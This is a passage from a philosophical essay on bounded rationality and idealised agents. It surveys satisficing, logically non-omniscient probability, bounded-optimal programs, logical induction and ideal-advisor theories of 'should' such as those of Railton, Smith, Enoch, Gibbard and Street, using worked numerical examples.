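This procedure doesn't refer to an ideal agent. But a seller who decides that $5,000 is satisfactory, and sells within the hour, has followed it faithfully and still done badly. Simon said that the minimum has to be set "reasonably", and he accepted that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader criterion of rationality that treats both as approximations. Satisficing can guide a limited agent's next step, but we still need a ranking to say that one way of satisficing is better than another. Simon's own ranking,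 in the appendix, comes from the full calculation that his seller cannot make.

### How long to think

The seller, or the shopper choosing olive oil before closing time, could never finish working out which procedure to use if every step needed a rational decision behind it. The shopper might weigh the chance of finding a better oil against the minutes it would take to compare another one. Weighing these also takes time, so she would first have to decide how long to spend on it, and that decision would take time as well. The economist Sidney Winter raised a version of this objection in 1975 against theories that treat the search for information as one more thing to optimise.

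The objection depends on the strange idea that a person can reason well only if she has first reasoned well about how to reason. Marta can add up a column of figures correctly without ever deciding to carry the tens. Training or habit can start a procedure, and we can ask afterwards whether it was a good one. Simon's seller escapes the regress because he adjusts his price when offers are poor, without first calculating whether adjusting it is worthwhile.

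Another reply is that the stakes shrink with each further decision. A better oil might be worth £2 to the shopper, choosing the right number of oils to compare might be worth 20p, and choosing how long to think about that number is worth next to nothing. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain mathematical conditions, the endless series of decisions about decisions settles to a well-defined solution. His result is reassuring about the concept, but it doesn't give the shopper a number she can use.

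These replies are enough if "should" is used to grade the shopper's procedure, because someone else with more time can do the grading. They are less complete as advice, because to learn how long to compare oils, she must either get the answer from someone else or use some of her ten minutes to work it out.

If procedures can be good or bad, what does this imply about the beliefs and choices they produce? Ramsey thought that we praise or blame an opinion according to the habit that produced it. In the 1970s Simon similarly called behaviour "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation. David Thorstad, in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, argues for judging procedures and their results separately. ("Zetetic" means to do with inquiry.) In one of his examples, a shop's head of security has seventeen hours of video of a suspected thief. The first hour gives her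 extremely convincing evidence, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. She has wasted her time, but her belief that the woman is a thief fits the evidence very well. In another, a mildly curious man wonders whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favour Mainz, so he stops there, though everything he knows, taken together, favours Lübeck. His inquiry was sensible, but his belief that Mainz has more people does not fit his evidence.

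On Thorstad's view, nobody has to revise either verdict, because one is about an inquiry and the other is about a belief. This seems right about the man and Mainz. He should not have gone on thinking, but whether he should believe that Mainz is larger could depend on whether one counts evidence that he has but has not called to mind.

### Personal probability without logical omniscience

Simon had changed the theory of choice but not the laws of probability. In 1967 Leonard Savage, whose work had made credences central to statistics, acknowledged the difficulty that remote digits of pi raise for them. That year Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability".

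Hacking replaced logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. Roughly, something is possible for a person if she does not know that it is false. He also insisted that a person can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the other because she has never drawn the conclusion. The laws of probability then need only small changes. The usual version requires a person's credence in "*p* or *q*" to be the sum of her credences in *p* and in *q* whenever logic rules out both being true, while Hacking's requires this whenever she knows that they cannot both be true. Similarly, she must give a credence of 1 to what she knows, rather than to every logical truth.

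Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi knows that it is exactly one of ten digits. If she gives each a credence of 0.1, her credences add up to 1 and she satisfies Hacking's laws. If she later calculates the digit, she rules out nine possibilities and her credences change, even though she has learnt nothing new about the world outside mathematics. A bookmaker who had already calculated the digit could take her money, but only as anybody with inside information could, and this would not show that her credences were inconsistent.

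This removes the demand that made ordinary coherence impossible for her, without requiring an ideal agent. But it is too lenient with some people. Hacking's laws apply only to what a person knows, however little effort she has put into finding things out. Marta knows every price on her bill and knows how to add, but if she hasn't yet added the prices up, she doesn't know the total, and the laws don't require her to work it out. They treat a sum that nobody could finish the same as one she couldn't be bothered to start, although leaving the first undone reflects a limit and leaving the second undone may well be irrational. The laws do require her credences to fit everything she knows at the time, which is a lot to ask of someone with a poor memory.

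### Minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), and in a book with the same title five years later, Christopher Cherniak asked how much logic a creature needs in order to have beliefs at all. It must have some. If a man seems to believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, but calmly stays below the dam, we begin to doubt that he believes these things. But agents are finite, so nobody can draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

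Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, illustrated the second point with a calculation. A truth table can test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has a row for each combination of true and false, so *n* logically independent propositions need 2ⁿ rows. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or nearly 3 × 10²³ rows a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. The table for 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not finish it. A human mind, by Cherniak's very rough estimate, contains three million items.

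The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this with 140 beliefs and says there are about 1.4 tredecillion (1.4 × 10⁴²) "pairs of beliefs" to check. That is the number of rows in the truth table, 2¹⁴⁰. There are only 9,730 pairs (140 × 139 ÷ 2), and someone who compared one pair a second would finish in under three hours. But comparing pairs is not enough, and the amount of work becomes impossible because the beliefs have to be considered all together. For example, "it is raining", "if it is raining, the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" are consistent two at a time but inconsistent together.

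The calculation shows less than it seems to, because a truth table is the most laborious method available. Computer programs can now check some sets of many thousands of propositions for consistency, when the sets have a convenient structure. But no known method is fast in every case. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that, for logic that includes "all" and "some", no algorithm can decide for every argument whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Cherniak concluded that a perfect logician would have to do something no computer could do, even with unlimited time and memory. He was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

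His alternative was that an agent must make some, though not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to it, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies. In practice, a minimally rational person sees the direct consequences of her beliefs and avoids blatant contradictions. Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences* describes the required competence as a cluster: a creature that could make no inferences would not be an agent, but an agent need not be able to make any particular one.

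Minimal rationality needs no ideal reasoner, although it needs logic to determine which inferences are sound. Its main weakness as an account of "should" is its low standard. The man who knowingly set out too late for his train easily counts as an agent with beliefs. We still want to say that he should have left earlier, and a test for whether he has beliefs at all cannot explain why.

One might keep logic as the standard but let other considerations outweigh it. *Logical norms as defeasible obligations* (De Benedetto and Marra, 2024) starts from two principles, that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs and that they ought to avoid inconsistency. The first would have people clutter their minds with the endless trivial consequences of any belief. The second would fault an author who has checked and believes every sentence in her book but also sensibly believes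 that it contains a mistake somewhere. Most philosophers have responded by weakening the principles, for instance by applying them only to conclusions the person is considering and treating them as reasons rather than duties.

De Benedetto and Marra keep the principles as strong as they were, but treat logical obligations as ones that other factors can override, as a medical emergency can override a promise to meet a friend. These factors include time, effort and memory, and what a person ought to believe all things considered is a trade-off between them and logic. This is attractive because a missed inference can still count as a logical shortcoming even when the thinker was right not to pursue it. But only an ideal agent could still fully meet the logical obligation, and the all-things-considered verdict depends on how much weight each factor gets.

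### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way to make such trade-offs exact. Take a machine *M*, an environment *E* and a utility function *U* that scores outcomes. Running a program *l* on *M* in *E* has an expected utility *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on *M* has a higher *V*. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the world carries on while the machine computes, so *V* already includes any harm from delay. Russell and Subramanian were writing about artificial agents, but their definition applies to anything that can be described as a machine running a program.

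Suppose a firm's computer must send a delivery van its route within sixty seconds, or the van loses its slot and the score for the day is 0. The shortest possible round trip scores 100, and a route loses one point for each per cent of extra length. An exact program measures every possible round trip, at 10,000 a second, and gives no answer until it has finished. With ten stops there are 1,814,400 round trips, so the program takes about three minutes and scores 0. A shortcut program that always goes to the nearest remaining stop answers at once with a route that is, say, 20 per cent too long. On some days there are only eight stops, and the exact program finishes in two seconds.

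| Program | Eight stops (30% of days) | Ten stops (70% of days) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every round trip | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Always go to the nearest remaining stop | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Count the stops, then use the exact method for eight and the shortcut for ten | 100 | 80 | 86 |

The third program is the best of these, though a better one might exist. On a computer four times as fast, the exact method would finish the ten-stop routes in about 45 seconds and score 100 every day. So a bounded-optimal program is best only for a particular machine and environment. A perfect reasoner given the same map would find the shortest route immediately, but the definition of bounded optimality doesn't refer to a perfect reasoner, and failing to match one is not a defect in the firm's computer.

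This also deals with the regress, much as Ramsey's counting did, because the computer only has to run the best program, not work out that it is the best.

Finding such a program means finding the best of all the programs that the machine could run, including any that nobody has thought of, and for interesting machines the search is hopeless. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, once problems are complex enough, the program would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. They proved that one can build such programs for certain tasks with deadlines.

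The definition also takes a designer's viewpoint. Someone has to supply the environment, its probabilities, and the scoring. A designer can install a better program on a delivery firm's computer, but Marta cannot reprogram herself. Telling her that she should have been running a different program evaluates her but gives her little to act on, unless a teacher or an earlier decision of her own could have changed her habits.

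Digits of pi are a problem for bounded optimality. Suppose the environment consists of a single question, whether the millionth digit is a 7. One program the machine can run happens to have the correct answer stored in it, and prints it without calculating anything. That program is bounded-optimal, so by this standard Marta should be certain of the right answer, which is the demand that bounded standards were meant to remove. One can avoid this by scoring programs over a wide range of questions, so that storing all the answers would take too much memory. Or one can say that the designer does not know the digit either and must use her own probabilities for it, but then she needs a theory of what credence to give to mathematics she has not worked out.

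### Counting the cost of thought

Psychologists have used bounded optimality mainly to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). A researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then lists the procedures the mind might plausibly use and how much time and effort each takes. She works out which procedure has the highest expected benefit after subtracting that time and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they don't match, she revises her assumptions about the mind and tries again.

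A simple model shows how this can make sense of hasty judgement. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions by recalling separate examples, each of which points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and going with the majority. One example makes her right 70 per cent of the time, three 78.4 per cent and five 83.7 per cent. If a right answer is worth 10p and recalling each example takes effort equivalent to half a penny, she averages 6.5p with one example, 6.3p with three and 5.9p with five, so she does best to go by the first example that comes to mind. If a right answer is worth 20p, recalling five examples is better than one, three or seven.

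The result depends on which procedures are listed and how much weight effort is given. A researcher with enough freedom to adjust these could make almost any mistake look like a sensible way to save effort. The psychology therefore needs independent measurements of that weight. The problem is worse for a theory of what people should do, because if laziness counts as giving effort a high weight, the lazy thinker becomes rational by definition. Such choices also underlie the later charge that bounded standards are merely conventional. The standard is still idealised in that it requires the optimum, but this is now the best procedure on a psychologist's list rather than the best of all programs.

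Thorstad states a deliberately weak norm: if an inquiry uses up something valuable, that is a reason against it. This is enough to criticise the sixteen wasted hours of video without knowing the ideal number of hours. But the norm does not specify how strong the reason is, so it settles only the easy cases.

### Credences that nobody can exploit for ever

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives a partial answer to the designer who needs probabilities for unsolved mathematics. It adapts Ramsey's idea of someone trading against a person's credences by placing limits on the trader.

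A logical inductor is a market in mathematical claims that no efficient trader exploits. Every day, the market sets a price between £0 and £1 on each claim. A share in a claim pays £1 if the claim is true, so the price acts as the market's credence. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are computer programs that use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its holdings have a possible value for each assignment of truth and falsehood that the proofs so far still allow. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

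Suppose that each day the market prices the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The digit is new each day and too distant for an efficient trader to calculate in time. If the price is always 5p, a trader can keep buying, with stakes small enough to limit its losses. Assuming that one digit in ten is a 7, as all the evidence on pi suggests, the trader gains about 5p a share on average as the digits become known, and its winnings grow for ever. This can't happen in a logical inductor, so its prices for such claims must approach 10p, unless an efficient program could find a pattern in the digits. This standard therefore favours the credence of one in ten, which seemed sensible but broke the laws of probability.

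Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program simulates a growing number of traders, limits their budgets, and sets each day's prices so that together they can gain hardly anything. They also proved that a logical inductor eventually gives high prices to theorems that follow a recognisable pattern, sometimes long before anyone proves them.

A logical inductor may be incoherent on any given day. In this respect the standard is far more forgiving than coherence, because Ramsey's bettor needs only one set of losing bets to show that credences are faulty, whereas an efficient trader must be able to make unlimited gains. But the program that meets the standard is hopelessly slow, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. One could replace the prices for the first billion days with any numbers and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion,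 so it does not rule out any credence that Marta might have this evening. The criterion applies to a method of forming credences over an endless future. In the limit the prices obey the laws of probability in full, so the standard still includes the ideal agent's coherence as the end point of the process.

### Learning what to choose

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, extends this approach from belief to choice. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives it. A "hypothesis" is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and an estimate of its reward.

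Oesterheld and colleagues set two conditions. First, in the long run, the agent's estimates must not on average exceed the rewards it receives. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may continue to disregard the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards against predictions in those tests grows without limit.

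Suppose that each day the agent can either take a guaranteed 20p or bet on a new, distant digit of pi, winning £1 if the digit is below five. One hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts an average return of at least 45p. Since this is more than 20p, the agent has to test it. The bet returns about 50p on average, so the prediction holds up and the agent cannot settle for an estimate of 20p. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts an average of at least 90p. The actual average is about 40p lower, so the agent is free to ignore this hypothesis.

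The theory also deals with a case in which perfect foresight leads to contradiction. Option A pays 50p. Option B contains £1 if the agent chooses A on that occasion, and nothing if it chooses B. An ideal agent that knows every logical consequence of its own program knows in advance which it will choose. If it knows it will choose A, B contains £1, and it seems it should have chosen B. If it knows it will choose B, B is empty, and it should have chosen A.

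An agent that meets the two conditions avoids this problem. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 50p is always correct, so the agent's estimates must be at least 50p, with a finite number of exceptions. Its estimates cannot exceed its average reward in the long run, and it gets nothing whenever it picks B, so it must pick A almost all the time. Defenders of ideal agents can reply that the argument is wrong about what B would pay if the agent chose it. They may be right, but then the ideal agent needs a theory of what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do, and unlimited computing power does not provide one.

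These conditions don't need the designer's probabilities or an optimum over all programs. They assume instead that the agent can keep testing forever and that no test does lasting harm. Dora, still avoiding the dentist, has only one bad tooth. If she tests the advice to leave it alone and loses the tooth, she can't get it back, however many later decisions she makes.

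## Since 1952: "should" defined by an improved version of the agent

Dora has to decide about her tooth only once. It would help her to have an adviser who knew how each choice would turn out and cared what happened to her. From the 1950s onwards, several philosophers defined "right", "good" or "should" in terms of an imagined figure roughly like this. Their theories make normative claims depend directly on ideal reasoners, since each implies that A should do X if and only if the ideal figure would approve of A doing X or want A to do it.

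### Four definitions

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed the ideal observer theory, which defines ethical terms by how any ideal observer would react. Roughly, A should do X if and only if any ideal observer would approve of A's doing X rather than anything else A could do. The observer knows all non-ethical facts, can imagine them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal stake in the outcome. The shop assistant who finds a purse should therefore hand it in if a spectator who could picture the owner's distress, and had no use for the cash, would approve. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid making the definition circular.

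Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), looked to the agent's own desires, whereas Firth's observer need have nothing in common with the agent. Brandt considered what those desires would be after "cognitive psychotherapy", which means calling the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly. On this view, A should do X if and only if A would choose X once his desires had been through this process and he was making full use of the same facts. For example, a man bitten by a terrier at the age of four might lose his fear of dogs if he often reflected on how rarely they bite. Brandt limited the facts to those available from the science and public evidence of the day, so his improved agent is far from omniscient.

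Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, removed that limit by imagining A+, a version of a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Something is good for A, morality aside, if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A+ would want A to pursue if A+ were about to be in A's place. If we also assume that A should do what is best for him, then A should do X if and only if A+ would want A to do X. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

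The fourth definition, from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that A has a reason to do X in certain circumstances if and only if A would desire that he do X in those circumstances if he were fully rational. Full rationality partly consists in having the relevant information, but in *Ethics and the A Priori* Smith also describes an idealised set of desires as one that conforms to all the principles of reason governing desires. His definition therefore depends less on the ideal agent than it seems to, because we have to say what those principles are before we can say what a fully rational person would want. The ideal agent then illustrates the principles, much as Kant's holy will illustrates the moral law.

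Railton says more explicitly that Lonnie would do better to drink water because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus wants what he does. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and gives a credence of one-fifth to a particular rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains the credence, not the other way round. Railton suggests that a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs would let us drop the imaginary A+. But nobody has such a theory, and without one it is hard to explain why Lonnie's dehydration matters to his good and the colour of his suitcase does not, except by saying that Lonnie-Plus would respond to one and ignore the other.

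### How improvement can remove a reason

In 1978 Robert Shope described a mistake he called the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a claim in terms of what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that meeting the condition would change whether the claim was true.

Suppose "Marta should use the calculator" meant that Marta would use it if she were an ideal reasoner. An ideal Marta would see the total at a glance and leave the phone in her coat, so the definition implies that the real Marta has no reason to fetch it. But she does have a reason, because she is likely to make a mistake and an ideal reasoner isn't. The definition also leaves out reasons to learn, since an agent who already knows everything has nothing to learn, and reasons to seek help, since a man with perfect self-control doesn't need a friend to look after his cigarettes.

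The same mistake can lead us to credit people with reasons they don't have. A chess grandmaster might be right to sacrifice her queen because she can find the next fifteen moves, but a beginner who copies her will lose his queen and not know what to do next.

Smith's best-known case, which he adapted from Gary Watson, has both faults. A man has lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. But if he walks over as he is, he may well hit his opponent. He should go to the locker room and cool off, which his calm self would have no reason to do.

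Smith uses the case to distinguish two models of how an ideal self bears on a real one. On the example model, a person should do what his ideal self would want to do in the ideal self's own circumstances, so the squash player should shake hands. On the advice model, a person should do what his ideal self would want him to do as he actually is, so the squash player should leave. Overton (1996), in *Internal Reasons*, a review of Smith's paper of that name, expresses the difference by saying that it is better to ask the ideal self what he would do if he were me than to ask what I would do if I were him.

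Suppose the ideal self scores a friendly handshake at 10, going to the locker room at 6, and hitting the opponent at −50. If the player will lose his temper with probability *p* on walking over, walking over is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*, which is more than 6 only when *p* is below one-fifteenth. The ideal self would shake hands, because for him *p* is 0. For a player with an even chance of lashing out, walking over is worth −20. The player's flaw changes *p* but not the scores. In the terms of Kratzer's account of "ought", the advice model takes the ranking from the ideal self and the fixed circumstances, including the anger, from the actual person.

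Railton's definition already has this structure. He notes that A+ would want no more information for himself, since he already has all of it, but might still want A to get some. The advice model thus restores Marta's reason to use her phone and everyone's reasons to learn. It does not determine which of the agent's flaws the adviser should hold fixed. If the squash player could calm down by taking three deep breaths, perhaps the best advice is to take them and then shake hands, even if he won't actually take them. Philosophers usually argue about this using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never get round to writing the review.

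### Disputes about the advice model

Smith developed the two models as interpretations of a claim by Bernard Williams, usually called internalism about reasons. On this view, someone has a reason to do something only if good deliberation, starting from what she already cares about, could move her to do it. The claim is appealing because a reason that could never move her, however well she deliberated, seems to have little to do with her.

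Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that a theory linking reasons to advice is not a form of internalism. The second claim has some force, because the fact that a wiser person would want the player to leave does not show that the player could be moved to leave. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice model depends too closely on the actual agent's psychology to explain anything except internal reasons. That is plausible if the adviser has to work with the player's own concerns, such as not wanting to end up at a police station.

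The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Smith's collected essays, *Ethics and the A Priori*, defends the example model differently. On this view, the ideal self must still be recognisably the same man, so he would understand the anger and might set a suitable example by leaving the court in a dignified way. The review also defends the model on the grounds that some people resent advice when they are angry and respond better to an example. That is true, but it concerns what would persuade the man, while Smith's models are about what makes it true that he should go. And an ideal self who makes a dignified exit only so that his angry counterpart can copy him is already taking the counterpart's anger into account, so he is giving advice by demonstration.

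An adviser may also be too remote from the person he advises. In 1994 David Sobel suggested that an ideal self might regard the life of his ordinary self much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that he would be better off dead. That conclusion would reflect the gap between the two selves rather than how well the ordinary life is going. Railton admits a similar problem. Giving someone enough information to find out his interests may change his psychology and so disturb what one wanted to measure, and he says that attributions of interests need to allow for this. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, adds two conditions: the idealised desires must concern circumstances similar enough to those the actual agent may be in, and the ideal agent's dispositions must stay the same when those circumstances change slightly. These conditions help, but deciding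 which circumstances are similar enough is a matter of judgement.

### Whether there is a single informed viewpoint

Loeb (1995) describes theories that equate a person's good with her fully informed desires as "enormously popular". These theories assume there is a fact about what she would want if fully informed. Several critics have doubted this, for different reasons.

David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that there is more than one vivid way to present the same facts. A woman deciding whether to become a surgeon might watch films of operations or study tables of survival rates. Both are accurate, but the films may put her off and the tables may inspire her. Full information determines which facts she considers, but not how she pictures them, and her desires may depend on how she pictures them.

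Sobel's criticism, in a 1994 paper, focused on what it takes to know a way of life. Someone comparing a quiet life in a village with a busy one in a city might need to live both to know what each is like. But the village may seem dull after the city, or the city unbearably loud after the village. Her memory could be wiped between the two and fully restored at the end, but the number of possible lives is huge, and a person who recovered thousands of them at once might be in no condition to choose. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life can require a particular character, and no one can combine the trust of someone who has never been betrayed with the wariness of someone who has. A being that somehow managed it would be so unlike the original person that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should count for her.

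Railton anticipated part of this. He argues that people can say fairly definitely how small changes in belief would affect someone's desires, and that a long series of such changes might lead to A+. He adds that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing every belief might fix the desires too. He calls each step a big "if". The first assumes that the order of the changes does not matter, which the example of the village and the city puts in doubt. If A+ found several ways of life equally appealing, Railton would say only that they are equally best for A. This is a good answer when the ways of life tie, but not when the village ranks first from one viewpoint and last from another.

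A more modest theory could give the woman full information about only the options in front of her. She can then compare the village with the city without living every possible life. But her separate comparisons may be inconsistent. She might prefer the village to the city, and the city to life at sea, yet not prefer the village to life at sea when she has full information about those two alone.

Firth and Smith also need different people to agree. Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so if two impartial and omniscient observers disagreed about an act, neither one's reaction could settle its moral status. Smith says that facts about what people would ideally want are too arbitrary to justify anything unless all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Williams thought that people with different starting points could have different reasons. Smith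 answers that people ordinarily talk simply about reasons, not about reasons relative to each person.

Overton doubts that seeking coherence would lead everyone to the same desires, since many different sets of desires could be equally unified. The Notre Dame review raises the case of people who do not care what others would want and never will. Smith cannot call them irrational without assuming what he has to show, so he must choose between holding that everyone has the same reasons and holding that reasons start from what each person cares about. Smith accepts that ideal agents' desires may not converge. He thinks there would then be no normative reasons, and nobody would have a reason to do anything, even drink water when dehydrated. Lonnie's reason to drink seems far more certain than any prediction about whether ideal agents would agree, which counts against making agreement part of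 the definition.

In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) denies that what we have reason to do is what we would desire if fully rational.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks what justifies these theories in appealing to an improved version of the agent. If a person's good depends on her desires, the obvious desires to use are the ones she actually has. Enoch compares idealising with looking after a watch. Changing the battery before checking the time makes sense because the time is independent of the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. Similarly, consulting a better-informed version of Lonnie makes sense if there is already a fact about what is good for him. But a theorist who holds that desires create that fact cannot give this reason for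 idealising.

Enoch argues that the theorist faces a dilemma. If she defines "should" by the agent's actual desires, she gets wrong answers, such as that Lonnie should drink milk. If she uses idealised desires, she may get the right answers, but then she seems to have adjusted the procedure to match values she already accepted.

Sobel (2009), now defending such theories in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that desires are about something, and that information gives a person a more accurate grasp of what the options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. This would not steer her towards an answer, and they could run the whole test without knowing what she was tasting. He also doubts that anyone rigging a procedure would choose this one, since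 critics often complain that nobody can know what a highly idealised agent would want.

Enoch was not persuaded, and titled his answer *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He could say that the test works because there is already a fact about which flavour she likes. Sobel can accept this, since the fact is about her tastes and not about a value independent of them. Sobel's reply seems sound, but it justifies only a modest improvement to the agent. Someone who has tasted both flavours understands what she is choosing between, but she may still be slow, forgetful and bad at sums. The reply does not obviously support giving her unlimited powers of thought, as Railton does, except where she needs them to understand the options.

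Enoch himself exempts theorists who admit that they are revising our ideas about value rather than describing them. Sobel counts many of the best-known defenders in this group, including Brandt and Railton, so the objection applies to fewer theories than it first seems to.

### Planning for someone else's position

Allan Gibbard's account has no adviser. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he explains what people are doing when they judge that A should do X, rather than giving a condition that makes the judgment true. To judge that A should do X is to plan to do X for the case of being in exactly A's position. People can plan in this sense for situations they will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon.

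The position being planned for includes the person's flaws. A spectator who thinks the squash player should go to the locker room has a plan for being that player, furious and with a racket in his hand. She doesn't have to imagine him calm or be free of flaws herself, since people with bad tempers can plan around them. The 2007 commenter's claim C, that there is no room for "should" once we assume agents are flawed, has little force against this account, because flawed agents evidently do plan.

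People sometimes use "should" without expressing a plan, which is a difficulty for any such account. Someone who says "if he should leave, then she should leave too" has not yet planned for either position. Gibbard's solution uses complete plans, or hyperplans, which each settle what to do in every conceivable situation. A judgement rules out some complete plans and leaves others open. If we consider only whether to leave, there are four complete plans for these two people's positions.

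| Complete plan | "If he should leave, she should leave too" | "He should leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave if him, leave if her | Left open | Left open |
| Leave if him, stay if her | Ruled out | Left open |
| Stay if him, leave if her | Left open | Ruled out |
| Stay if him, stay if her | Left open | Ruled out |

A person who accepts both statements has ruled out every plan except the first, so they are committed to concluding that the woman should leave. This explains why the inference is valid even though no part of it describes a fact about value.

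Gibbard uses complete plans to keep track of what a judgement excludes. The spectator can rule out every plan in which the angry player walks over to his opponent, without having to form any of them first. No human being has a complete plan, so an ideal agent seems to have returned, but it serves a different purpose from Railton's. Gibbard does not hold that people should do what a planner with a complete plan would do. No such rule is possible, because there are countless complete plans and they conflict.

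The ideal is harder to avoid with consistency. Suppose a woman in a quiz plans to press the button showing the millionth digit of pi, and also plans to press the button marked 3. Unless the digit is 3, no complete plan contains both, so in the model she counts as having ruled out everything, though she cannot tell that anything is wrong. The laws of probability place the same excessive demand on credences, and a defender of Gibbard needs something like Hacking's remedy, which uses possibilities that are open as far as the planner knows.

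Mistakes that are nobody's fault raise another problem. Steve Daskal argued in 2009 that Gibbard's view can deal with some judgements about innocent mistakes but not others, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Trouble might arise, for example, when a doctor gives a patient a pill that all the evidence recommends, but the pill kills him. An observer planning for the doctor's position, with only the doctor's evidence, will plan to give the pill. But people also say that the doctor should not have given it. To express that, the observer could plan for being the doctor but knowing what the pill would do. That is a plan for an improved version of the doctor, though one who knows only one more fact and is far from omniscient.

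### Starting from the agent's own values

Sharon Street starts from judgements that people already make about their reasons. On her view, roughly, a person has a reason to do something if and only if the judgement that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons, given the non-normative facts. Lonnie thinks he has reason to feel better. That judgement and the facts about dehydration together imply that he has reason to drink water. The conclusion does not depend on what an improved Lonnie would want.

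For Street, the rules of scrutiny come from what it is to judge that one has a reason. If Dora says she has conclusive reason to save her tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but sees no reason at all to go to one, Street would doubt that Dora really judges that she has conclusive reason to save it. This resembles constitutivism, but Street does not think that the nature of agency alone yields moral requirements. She accepts that a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued cruelty above everything would have reason to be cruel. Smith demanded convergence to exclude that kind of relativity.

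This rests on Street's view that values have no authority independent of anyone's attitudes. In a 2006 paper she imagined communities whose evaluative words picked out different properties, and argued that no standard apart from their attitudes and ours could determine whose sense of "good" was right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) sides with Timothy Williamson's reply that this does not rule out evaluative truths independent of anyone's mind, because the two communities may be talking about different things and both may be right. If so, Street's example does not establish her view of values, though her account of how reasons follow from values might still be correct for many of the reasons people have.

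The phrase "withstands scrutiny" may bring idealisation back. If it means scrutiny that the agent could actually carry out, lazy or slow thinkers will have fewer reasons than careful ones. If it means whatever follows from her values and all the facts, no one could work out most of what follows. The woman in the quiz wants to give the right answer, so she has reason to press whichever button shows the right digit, even though she cannot find out which it is. Street can reply that a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not any mathematician, real or ideal, ever proves it. This is a fair reply about what makes the claim true, and it provides a standard for grading her answer, but it gives her no advice she can use in time to answer.

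Conflicting values are a separate problem. Dora values keeping her tooth, but she also thinks her fear of the drill is a good reason to stay at home. Street suggests that the judgement that is more deeply the agent's own should prevail. On her account, depth depends on how strongly the agent holds the judgement and how central it is to her other values. Dora may hold one judgement more strongly while the other is more central, and even with unlimited computing power she could not work out how to weigh strength against centrality.

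## Since 1956: what to do when you expect to fall short

The angry squash player does better to leave the court than to shake hands as his calm self would. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, economists at the London School of Economics, proved that a government trying to copy a perfect economy can make a similar mistake.

### The second best

Economists already had a list of conditions that a perfectly efficient economy would satisfy. One is that every price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. No real economy satisfies them all, so a natural policy is to satisfy as many as possible. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) includes both Lipsey's and Lancaster's recollections. Lipsey recalled that Lancaster had long wondered why people cared so much about fulfilling some of the conditions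 when they could never fulfil all of them. Gradoz explains the idea with the example of a cook who wants to make a chocolate cake but discovers that she has no chocolate. She should buy a cake or make something else instead of carrying on with the rest of the recipe.

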